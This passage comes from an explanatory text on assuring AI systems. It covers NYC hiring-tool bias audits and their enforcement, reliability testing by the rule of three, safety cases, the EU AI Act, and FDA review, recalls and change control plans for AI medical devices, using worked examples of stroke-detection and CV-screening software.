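For tools that give each candidate a score, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed above and below the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The two groups' rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00, but if the employer interviews only the top 20, it will interview no women. Filippi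 and colleagues work for Holistic AI, which sells such audits, so they had no obvious commercial reason to criticise the law's method.

A single selection can change the ratio for a small group substantially. In the city's example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against white men. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading numbers but gives the smallest groups the least protection.

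The rules leave other matters to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The published audits show the consequences. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. In 54%, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition. An auditor may use invented test data when there are too few real applicants, and one audit relied on scores from a random-number generator, so it couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

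Missing data were a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the ratios. Suppose that, besides the 100 men and 100 women above, 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 120, or 33%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would rise to 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

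### Few audits and little enforcement

Most employers published neither an audit nor a notice. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers, and the students found audits from 18 and notices from 13.

The others didn't necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that decides its recruiters' opinions count as much as the CV tool's ranking can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't easily check this, so the law's reach depends largely on how employers describe their own hiring.

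New York City did little to check whether companies were complying with its AI hiring law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

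In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had warned the city council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The department had also received few complaints. Given what happened to the test calls, that number is a poor measure of how many people had something to complain about.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare. Enforcement may become tougher, since the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) also lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities.

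Connecticut's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires employers to tell applicants about automated tools but doesn't require a bias audit. Employers still have a reason to test for bias, because a court or the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of that testing in a discrimination case, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law avoids forcing all employers to use a poor metric, but it works only if rejected applicants can find enough evidence to bring a case.

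### Voluntary certification marks

A mark goes further than an audit because the certifier judges whether the results are good enough. IEEE, the engineering association, runs one such scheme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and bias. A mark could help an employer who can't interpret a table of impact ratios, provided the certifier publishes its criteria and names the version of the system it examined.

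Letting makers choose whether to apply and which certifier to use creates a problem. Those who expect to fail can stay away, and a certifier known to be strict may lose business to a lenient one. Something similar has happened with New York's audits, which were never meant to produce a verdict. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed" various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

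### Is ISO 9001 enough?

A simpler proposal is to require only ISO 9001 certification for medium-risk systems. People can usually correct a medium-risk system's errors, and ISO 9001 requires the maker to investigate the ones it hears about. Experienced auditors are available almost everywhere, and the certificate stays useful when the software changes, while a bias audit may not.

New York's experience supports this argument. The city targeted the product directly and required a calculation that can miss serious bias, but did little to check whether employers had done it. A company with 100 employees might protect applicants better by spending the same money on someone who investigates errors properly.

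However, that person needs to hear about the errors. When the text summariser gets a figure wrong, a reader can check it against the original and complain, so ISO 9001 is enough, and arguably more than enough, for an ordinary office summariser. A rejected job applicant has nothing to check the decision against, and the employer doesn't see who is missing from the shortlist, so the maker could receive no complaints even with an excellent complaints procedure.

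Under ISO 9001, the company can set its own fairness target and test for it, but an employer would then learn more from the test results than from the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 is a better fit because it covers effects on applicants, although it also lets the company choose the criteria.

A quality-management system is a sensible foundation for the CV tool, but someone also has to look for unreported errors. An impact assessment can identify the groups to compare. Someone independent of the developers should choose the comparison, or at least be free to reject it, because the original mistake was in the choice of test. This requires much less work than certifying the whole product.

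Employers can provide the missing data fairly cheaply by having recruiters read a random sample of rejected applications without knowing how the tool ranked them or whether the applicants were men or women. Of the 700 women the biased tool rejected, 200 were qualified, compared with 100 of the 700 rejected men. In a random sample of 100 rejected women and 100 rejected men, recruiters would expect to find about 29 qualified women and 14 qualified men.

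## How much testing does a high-risk system need?

An employer who finds that the CV tool rejected good applicants can still interview them. A hospital that discovers a missed stroke a month later can do much less for the patient, so it needs evidence that the software works before relying on it. Testing can provide that evidence, but the amount required grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls.

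### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and one use has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, an assessor needs a clean run so long that a system with a rate of *p* would manage it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

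The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Equivalently, *n* trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Claim | Highest tolerable rate | Clean testing needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stroke software's alerts reach the doctor | 1 failure in 100 alerts | 299 alerts | A day or so |
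| Driverless cars kill no more often than human drivers | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| Flight-control software almost never fails | 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years for one computer |

The figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND by Kalra and Paddock, who assumed that the cars would drive day and night at 25 miles an hour. The aircraft target is at the most demanding end of IEC 61508's strictest safety integrity level. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A tester with one computer would wait over a million years on average to see a single failure, and even with 10,000 computers the wait would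 be 114 years.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, reached much the same conclusion that year. They pointed out that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure.

Even a good system can easily fail a test that requires a clean run. If the alerts actually fail once in 200 times, half the rate the 1% limit allows, they have only a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. The assessor could allow one failure, but would then need 473 trials. A system right at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who can keep retaking the test will eventually pass.

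The part of the software that looks for strokes is meant to find 90% of them, so some misses are expected and the assessor has to estimate the miss rate. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures. If the program misses 8% of strokes, roughly 1,200 scans that show strokes would be enough. For deaths in driverless cars, the same precision would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars. Safer systems are therefore harder to prove safe, because their failures are rarer and take more testing to measure.

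Testing also takes less time when trials can run faster than the system acts in normal use. Butler and Finelli calculated that their million-year test would take only 16 days for a system that acts once a month, if each trial took a tenth of a second. The stroke software is closer to this case, because it can work through a year's stored scans quickly. Its maker is more likely to run short of scans with a reliable diagnosis than of time.

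### What a clean record assumes

The formula treats each trial as a random draw from the conditions the system will meet in use. Suppose the program finds the stroke in all 299 test scans, but only six of the patients are under 40. The miss rate for the whole group is below 1%, but six scans without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to 39% for patients under 40. A hospital that treats many young people can't rely on the 1% figure, and testing more scans of older patients won't help.

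Trials also have to be independent. Three hundred scans from 100 patients contain less information than 300 scans from 300 patients, because a program that copes with one scan of a patient will probably cope with the next. A self-driving car makes many decisions about nearly the same scene, and Salako and Muhammad consider independence approximate at best in such cases (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that, surprisingly, observing failures can allow confidence in a claimed limit to grow towards certainty. One plausible reason is that a few scattered failures suggest the tests covered different conditions.

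The record must also distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose a program makes 150 errors in 10,000 hospital scans, an error rate of 1.5%. If 500 of those scans showed strokes and 50 of the errors were missed strokes, the program missed one stroke in ten. Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor who has only the total number of errors can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious.

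Testing also requires somebody to establish the right answer. If a car's safety monitor brakes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so engineers have to simulate it, and the simulation may be wrong. If the stroke software and the doctor both miss a stroke, the hospital may record a success unless somebody checks the patient's later diagnosis.

Strictly, the count goes back to zero when the maker retrains the model or a hospital buys a new scanner. That seems too harsh for a small change, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a method for carrying over some of the evidence if the assessor can say how the old and new failure rates are likely to be related. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a vehicle that has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting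 raises confidence in the vehicle from about 84% to 90%, and adding more from the old setting helps very little. Even this gain depends on a prior judgement that the new setting is probably no worse.

### Evidence from outside the test

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor use that knowledge without exaggerating it. The assessor states a few beliefs that the evidence supports and assumes the worst about everything else.

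Suppose the engineers' records persuade an assessor, with 90% confidence, that the stroke software's alerts fail at most once in 10,000 times. The assessor assumes that otherwise the rate is just over the limit of one in 100. After *n* clean alerts, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the software is acceptable as:

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This method reaches 95% after 76 clean alerts, compared with 299 under the rule of three, although 95% means something slightly different in each case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could make road testing feasible when confidence in a vehicle is already fairly high. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cautions that the earlier evidence would have to justify very strong beliefs, and that the method doesn't solve every problem with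 extreme targets. If the assessor had no good reason for the initial 90%, testing 223 fewer alerts isn't justified.

The maker can earn that confidence by restricting where people may use the system. It could limit the stroke software to adults and two models of scanner, which makes it much easier to match the test conditions to real use. But a busy hospital may use it on a 15-year-old anyway, unless the program checks the patient's age and rejects the scan.

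Redundancy, or having a second system ready when the main one fails, protects less than simple calculations suggest, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. Butler and Finelli considered three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Two neural networks that learn from the same scans could easily share a weakness too.

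A more promising option is to pair the machine-learning system with a simple, conventional safety subsystem that engineers can verify rigorously, as the 2019 paper on road testing recommends. Light barriers serve this purpose for factory robots, but there is no equivalent for systems that spot strokes.

A doctor backs up the stroke software. If the software misses 10% of strokes and the doctor misses 5%, together they would miss only 0.5% if their mistakes were independent. If both struggle with the same faint strokes, they could miss as many as 5%, no better than the doctor alone. The figure could be even higher if doctors start to trust the software and read unflagged scans less carefully. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) describes a similar problem among drivers who supervise partly automated cars, whose attention fades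 and who trust the technology too much.

Formal verification avoids the rule of three. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the code meets it for every input the specification covers. They could prove, for example, that the alert software never drops a message between the program and the hospital's network. They can't prove that it finds every stroke, because that requirement has no precise specification. A proof also doesn't catch mistakes in the specification itself, which were the most common cause of the British control-system incidents described earlier.

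### Releasing in stages

If testing before release can't settle whether a system is reliable enough, the maker can release it to a few users first and use their experience as evidence for a wider release. By the rule of three, after *n* uses without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, another *n* uses would bring three failures on average, while a next stage one-tenth as large would bring 0.3.

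Increasing the total more cautiously takes longer, however. A maker that starts from 300 clean alerts and doubles the running total at each stage needs ten stages to reach 300,000, while one that adds a tenth to the total each time needs 73. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues that formalizes this idea as a policy called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation so far supports a prediction over a limited period ahead.

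The driverless-taxi company Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to other cities. By June 2026, it had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Collecting that much evidence about deaths took six years of public service, and Waymo changed the software during that time. Serious crashes are more common than deaths, so useful evidence about them arrived much sooner. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one would be enough.

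Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The independent IIHS study covers about 50 million miles from an earlier period, up to 2024, and a wider range of crashes. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers where they operate, but much weaker evidence that they would be safer in a new city. Waymo itself uses a safety case to judge whether its system is ready and treats the crash data as a check afterwards.

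Staged release works only if somebody counts both the failures and the uses. American rules require companies to report driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors. The researchers also had to read the reports on 736 crashes and judge which ones an ordinary driver would have reported, which would be impractical for a fleet many times larger. For the stroke software, a hospital would have to trace patients the program had cleared and check whether any had actually had a stroke.

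The people in the early stages bear more of the risk and may not know it. Running the software with its results hidden, as suggested earlier for factory inspection, avoids most of that risk but can't show how doctors will act once they see the alerts.

### Building a safety case

A maker may end up with a test set, a mathematical proof, a hospital trial and a monitoring plan, none of which is sufficient alone. A safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 requires for self-driving vehicles, connects them to a specific claim. It has four main elements:

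- a claim about how safe the system is, for a stated use
- an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones and explains why they add up to it
- evidence for each smaller claim
- defeaters, which are reasons why the evidence or the argument might be wrong

The method developed in the British nuclear industry. After a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, it spread to offshore oil and then to the railways. Operators had to explain to a regulator why their installation was safe, which suited industries where no two plants were alike. Developers of frontier models have since borrowed the method.

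For the stroke software, the main claim might be that version 5, used on adults in hospitals with either of two scanner models, does not delay treatment compared with the hospitals' previous practice, provided that a doctor reads every scan within an hour. The supporting claims could look like this (the details are invented):

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The program finds at least 90% of strokes | 1,200 stroke scans from eight hospitals, none of which supplied training data | Very few of the patients are under 40 |
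| Alerts reach the doctor within three minutes | 299 clean test alerts, and a proof about the messaging code | Phone reception is poor in part of the hospital |
| Doctors still read unflagged scans carefully | Reading times and later diagnoses from a three-month trial | Doctors become less careful after the trial |
| The results still hold after release | A fixed model and monthly checks of missed strokes | A scanner update changes the images |

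The argument is that a patient loses time only if the program or its alert fails and the doctor then reads the scan later than before. An assessor would challenge each step. The maker could answer the objection about younger patients by collecting more scans or by narrowing the claim to people over 40. Narrowing the claim takes less work and is honest, as long as hospitals use the program only for patients over 40.

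A main claim about average performance can hide harm to particular groups. Phil Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that average failure rates can miss "risk hot-spots", such as when a technology shifts danger from one group to another. If the stroke software speeds up treatment on average but slows it down for women, the main claim could be true and the software could still be unacceptable.

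A safety case can also end up merely justifying what people already believe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft's safety case had failed to address the danger that probably destroyed it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the people responsible had treated the case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe. In effect, they relied on its clean record without asking how strong that evidence was.

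Nimrod is a good reason to make the search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) an explicit step and to assign it to someone who didn't write the argument. Even then, the assessor has to judge, without a formula, how much a hospital trial makes up for a limited test set.

### From legal text to a measurement

The EU AI Act requires evidence for its own list of claims, but its wording is too general to test directly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) turns the Act's duties for listed high-risk systems into 66 checks. Thirteen are tests of how the system behaves or what its data contain. The other 53 are controls, such as looking for a policy, a log or a named person in charge. None of the checks has a numerical pass mark, and the list leaves out industry standards such as ISO 14971, so the stroke software's maker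 would need to meet those as well.

The Swedish vehicle maker Scania is testing software that looks for cyberattacks on the networks inside vehicles, and Buscemi and colleagues applied the checks to it. Two of the Act's requirements show how much work is still needed to turn the legal text into a number.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. The only check that Buscemi and colleagues list under accuracy and uncertainty is calibration, which is whether the model's stated confidence matches its performance. For Scania, the evidence would include calibration curves, which plot confidence against performance. For the stroke software, a tester could collect 500 scans that the program rated as 80% likely to show a stroke and count how many did. If the program were well calibrated, about 400 would. If only 300 did, doctors would be giving the program's warnings too much weight.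 Somebody still has to decide how close to 400 the count must be.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, intervene and overrule it. The corresponding check is whether a person can take control at any time during operation. In the Scania example, engineers and operators can override the software's decisions and correct its labels "during development". This is useful, but it is little evidence of what a driver or fleet manager could do on the road.

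A button that lets the doctor dismiss the stroke software's verdict would probably satisfy the check as written. To test whether oversight works, a hospital could mix scans with deliberately wrong verdicts into a training session and count how many the doctors correct. If they corrected all of 60 wrong verdicts, the rule of three would put their failure rate below about 5%. That estimate would hold only if the planted mistakes were as hard to spot as the software's real ones and the doctors were as busy as on a normal night shift.

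## What has the approval of AI medical devices shown?

Medicine has required AI products to pass a review before sale for longer than any other field. The earliest device on the US government's list of AI medical products dates from 1995, and the list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Researchers can use these records to check how much evidence makers had before release and what went wrong afterwards.

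### Three routes to the American market

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, with class III the highest. The class largely determines which review a device needs, and some low-risk devices need none. Most AI devices are in class II and take the 510(k) route, in which the maker has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale.

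If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request. Class III devices normally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. IntuitionLabs counted the entries on FDA's list, which the agency itself does not consider comprehensive:

| Route | Usual case | What the maker has to show | AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Class II, with a similar device on sale | Substantial equivalence to that device | 1,553 (96.2%) |
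| De Novo | A new type of device with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, without relying on a predicate | 40 (2.5%) |
| Premarket approval | Class III | Safety and effectiveness, with the strongest evidence | 21 (1.3%) |

FDA "clears" devices on the 510(k) route and "approves" only those that go through premarket approval, so "FDA-approved AI" is usually the wrong term.

The stroke software would belong to an existing type, radiological triage and notification software, so its maker would look for a predicate among similar programs. A missed stroke can do irreversible harm, yet the software would be in the middle risk class, presumably because a doctor still reads the scan.

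A De Novo decision makes the route to market easier for the next company. For example, FDA issued an order in June 2026 on software that takes measurements from radiological images, and later makers can use the first such product as a predicate and take the 510(k) route, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains.

Comparing a new device with a predicate saves work, but it can pass on the predicate's weaknesses. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues point out in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) that many predicates lack rigorous clinical testing themselves. Small losses could also add up. Suppose each new stroke program's detection rate is one percentage point lower than its predicate's, and FDA accepts each difference as minor. The fifth successor's rate would then be five points lower than the original's.

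FDA also regulates how the maker works. Its Quality Management System Regulation, in effect since 2 February 2026, adopts ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices, with some additions. According to FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), the agency neither requires nor issues ISO 13485 certificates, and it can still inspect companies that have one. Its inspectors can now read internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they couldn't under the old rules. This gives them a better view of the company, though staff may write these documents less frankly if they know FDA could read them.

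### How much clinical evidence makers publish

In a retrospective study of the stroke software, researchers would run it on stored scans. In a prospective study, they would plan the test before collecting data from new patients. This could also show how doctors respond to the alerts. Most AI devices reach the market without a published prospective study, though researchers disagree about how many have one.

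*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices. The public documents reported a clinical study for 505 of them, but only 41 of these studies were prospective and 12 were randomised trials. The documents didn't give the design of 259 studies, so the true numbers could be higher. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to review the summaries of 1,227 devices and found that about 10% mentioned prospective testing. That share has barely changed over the years, but the share that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%.

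Abulibdeh and colleagues applied a stricter test, whether a device had a trial in the public register ClinicalTrials.gov, and found that only 34 of 1,357 devices (2.5%) did. They relied on links from the FDA's pages, so they would have missed any trial that those pages didn't mention. Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or disability. Most of the others measured accuracy or something similar. For the stroke software, accuracy would be the share of strokes it finds, but a patient benefits only if the alert leads to earlier treatment.

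Requiring a trial of patient outcomes for every device would be excessive, since some products only clean up an image or measure an organ. A lack of public evidence also doesn't prove that the FDA saw none. Li and colleagues note that a full submission often runs to hundreds of pages, while the public summaries average about eleven. But a hospital choosing between two AI programs for stroke has only the summaries, unless the makers volunteer more.

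### Recalls of devices with and without clinical studies

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against FDA recall records. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), several more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of these. After adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

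Lee and colleagues also found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for 510(k) devices in general. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended, and a device on sale for only ten months can only have had an early recall.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. The companies may also sell more devices and have more staff looking for faults, in which case some of their recalls would reflect good monitoring.

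A later study gives reason for caution about the link with clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 were recalled.

| Type of device | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|
| Clinical study reported | 13 of 505 (2.6%) |
| No clinical study | 17 of 218 (7.8%) |
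| No information about a study | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
| Software alone | 14 of 664 (2.1%) |
| Software combined with hardware | 29 of 239 (12.1%) |

Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but hardware made a bigger difference. A scanner that contains AI can be recalled because of a faulty cable. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other characteristics, a typical device's estimated risk of recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one. The uncertainty ranges, about 1% to 13% and about 2% to 17%, overlap almost completely. Missing information about a study was associated with a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the plausible range, 0.84 to 3.52, includes no difference.

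Li and colleagues found that devices with clinical testing had a first report of malfunction, injury or death at less than half the rate of other devices (hazard ratio 0.43, range 0.24 to 0.75). They call this analysis exploratory because of known limitations in the reports and in the 510(k) data. The language model agreed with human readers only 81% of the time on whether clinical testing had taken place. Devices whose predicate had a history of such reports got their own first report at nine times the usual rate. Weaknesses may pass from predicate to successor, but some companies may also report more problems than others.

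All three studies link clinical testing to fewer recalls, plausibly because testing finds faults before release. They cannot show how many recalls a legal requirement would prevent, because companies that choose to run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways.

### What recalls can and cannot show

A low recall rate could mean that AI devices are safe or that nobody is checking, because a recall happens only after somebody finds a problem and the company acts on it. Many AI failures are hard to notice. In comments on a proposal to reduce the FDA's reviews, RSNA, the radiologists' society, warned of silent failures such as missed findings and delayed diagnoses. A stroke that both the software and the doctor miss may never appear in the records.

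The records are also imprecise. Li and colleagues describe a 78-year-old woman who died inside an MRI scanner during an examination for a suspected stroke. The manufacturer classified the event as an injury, but the language model and all four human reviewers classified it as a death. The report is counted among those for AI devices, although it concerned the scanner's head coil and the position of a camera, not the quality of any AI output.

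Recall studies include only devices that passed a review. They have no comparison group of similar products that were sold without one, so they can't show how much harm the reviews prevented.

A dispute in 2026 provides more direct evidence. Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, had petitioned FDA to exempt four types of product from 510(k) review under certain conditions. One type was triage software, which would include the stroke program. FDA refused on 1 April. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that FDA's reply described all the devices it had cleared under one product code over several years. FDA had initially put all of their applications on hold, in each case partly because of flaws in the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had clearance for similar software.

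This is good evidence that outside review finds flaws in testing that experienced companies miss. However, the FDA chose the example while defending its own role. A hold also doesn't prove that a device was dangerous, since some makers may only have needed to repeat a test or explain it better.

The petition also argued that radiologists would easily notice if such software got worse. FDA replied that the correct diagnosis often isn't available in time. A doctor looking at a suspicious mammogram, for example, may need biopsy results to find out whether the software was right.

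Recall figures don't include the harm done when review delays a useful device. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai argues that the US is behind other countries in access to such tools and that this harms patients. If a new stroke program would prevent ten cases of serious disability a month, a six-month review would result in sixty more cases. That figure is right only if the program works, which the review is meant to establish.

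### A plan for changes

Clearance applies to a particular version of a device, but the maker will usually want to improve the device. *Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* found that software changes contribute substantially to recalls of AI devices. But reviewing every update in full would delay improvements, and a maker might keep an outdated model to avoid the work.

FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its original application, and FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the plan three parts. For version 5 of the stroke software, they might look like this (the details are invented):

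- **Planned changes.** The maker will retrain the model every month on new scans from the same two scanner models. The software will still be for adults, and a doctor will still read every scan.
- **Method.** The maker will test each new version on 1,200 stroke scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90%. In no age group may the rate be more than five points below that of version 5. False alarms have a limit too.
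- **Impact assessment.** New training data could improve results for some patients and worsen them for others, so the maker explains how the separate limits for age groups deal with this risk.

Suppose version 6 finds 1,110 of the 1,200 strokes, or 92.5%. The confidence interval runs from about 91% to 94%, so version 6 passes the overall test. But of the 60 strokes in patients under 40, version 5 found 54 (90%) and version 6 finds only 45 (75%), so the maker can't release version 6 under the plan. If the plan had covered only the overall rate, version 6 would have gone to hospitals without further FDA review.

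Comparing each version with version 5 also prevents a gradual decline. If the plan compared each version only with the one before it, the rate for younger patients could fall by five points every month and each version would still pass.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of passing by luck. A version that really finds exactly 90% of strokes has about a 2.5% chance of passing the overall test. If the maker tries twelve such versions in a year, each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. Testing them all on the same scans might be worse, because engineers could adapt the model to those scans. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each one.

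Changes outside the plan still need FDA review if they are significant enough to require a new application, as StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* explains. Extending the software to children would clearly qualify. So would telling doctors that scans without an alert can wait until morning, even with no change to the model, because any condition the software missed would then do more harm.

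Few companies use these plans so far. IntuitionLabs cites 10.2% as the share of new AI clearances that included one by 2025. Preparing a plan takes work, and the maker has to know fairly precisely what it will want to change.

### When an updated system counts as a new one

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach. A system counts as new and needs another conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the maker did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the maker planned and assessed at the start don't require another assessment, so the monthly retraining of the stroke software could continue under one assessment in the EU as well.

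The main difference is who checks the plan. FDA reviews it for the stroke software, and in the EU a notified body would. The CV tool's maker assesses its own system, so it would also decide which future changes its assessment covers. The maker could plan to retrain the tool every month and test only whether it shortlists men and women at equal rates, without needing anyone outside the company to approve that test.

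The Act's wording also leaves room for disagreement, because it sets no numerical threshold for when a change affects compliance. If an unplanned update raised the stroke software's detection rate from 91% to 93% but lowered it for patients under 40, it would be unclear whether the update had affected compliance.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a similar case, in which software helps an emergency department decide which patients to treat first. After a disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, the maker retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness rules and changes how the program explains its decisions. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable and the maker insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians think it needs a new assessment.

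Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if its function, the requirements it has to meet, and its overall level of performance against them don't change. By this test, the emergency software has probably become a new system, unless the maker planned for the changes. Ferrario argues that the Act already covers the first two conditions in substance but doesn't specify how to measure the third.

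The proposal makes companies write down what they promise, which would help an auditor. But it combines many requirements into a single score. For the stroke software, better results for older patients could cancel out worse results for younger ones, leaving the score unchanged. Separate limits, as in the change plan above, would avoid this.

Ferrario finds a larger gap in how the Act treats two systems that exist at the same time. Suppose two companies sell the stroke software under different names, with slightly different alert settings. If a hospital finds that one version misses strokes in younger patients, the authorities have to decide whether the other company must act as well. The Act has no general test for this. The FDA's substantial equivalence standard attempts to provide one, though its purpose is to let new products onto the market, not to trace faults between them.

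An approval can also become outdated even if the software stays the same. A hospital may buy a new scanner or start treating a younger population, and rules about changes the maker makes may not cover this. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. That would require someone to check how the device performs in practice, but hospitals could lose a useful product if its maker decided a small market didn't justify the cost.

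### Hiring tools and general-purpose models

If companies with a previous FDA clearance still submit flawed tests to the agency, an employer shouldn't assume that version 4.3 of the CV tool is fair just because version 4.2 was, or because the maker has a certified management system.

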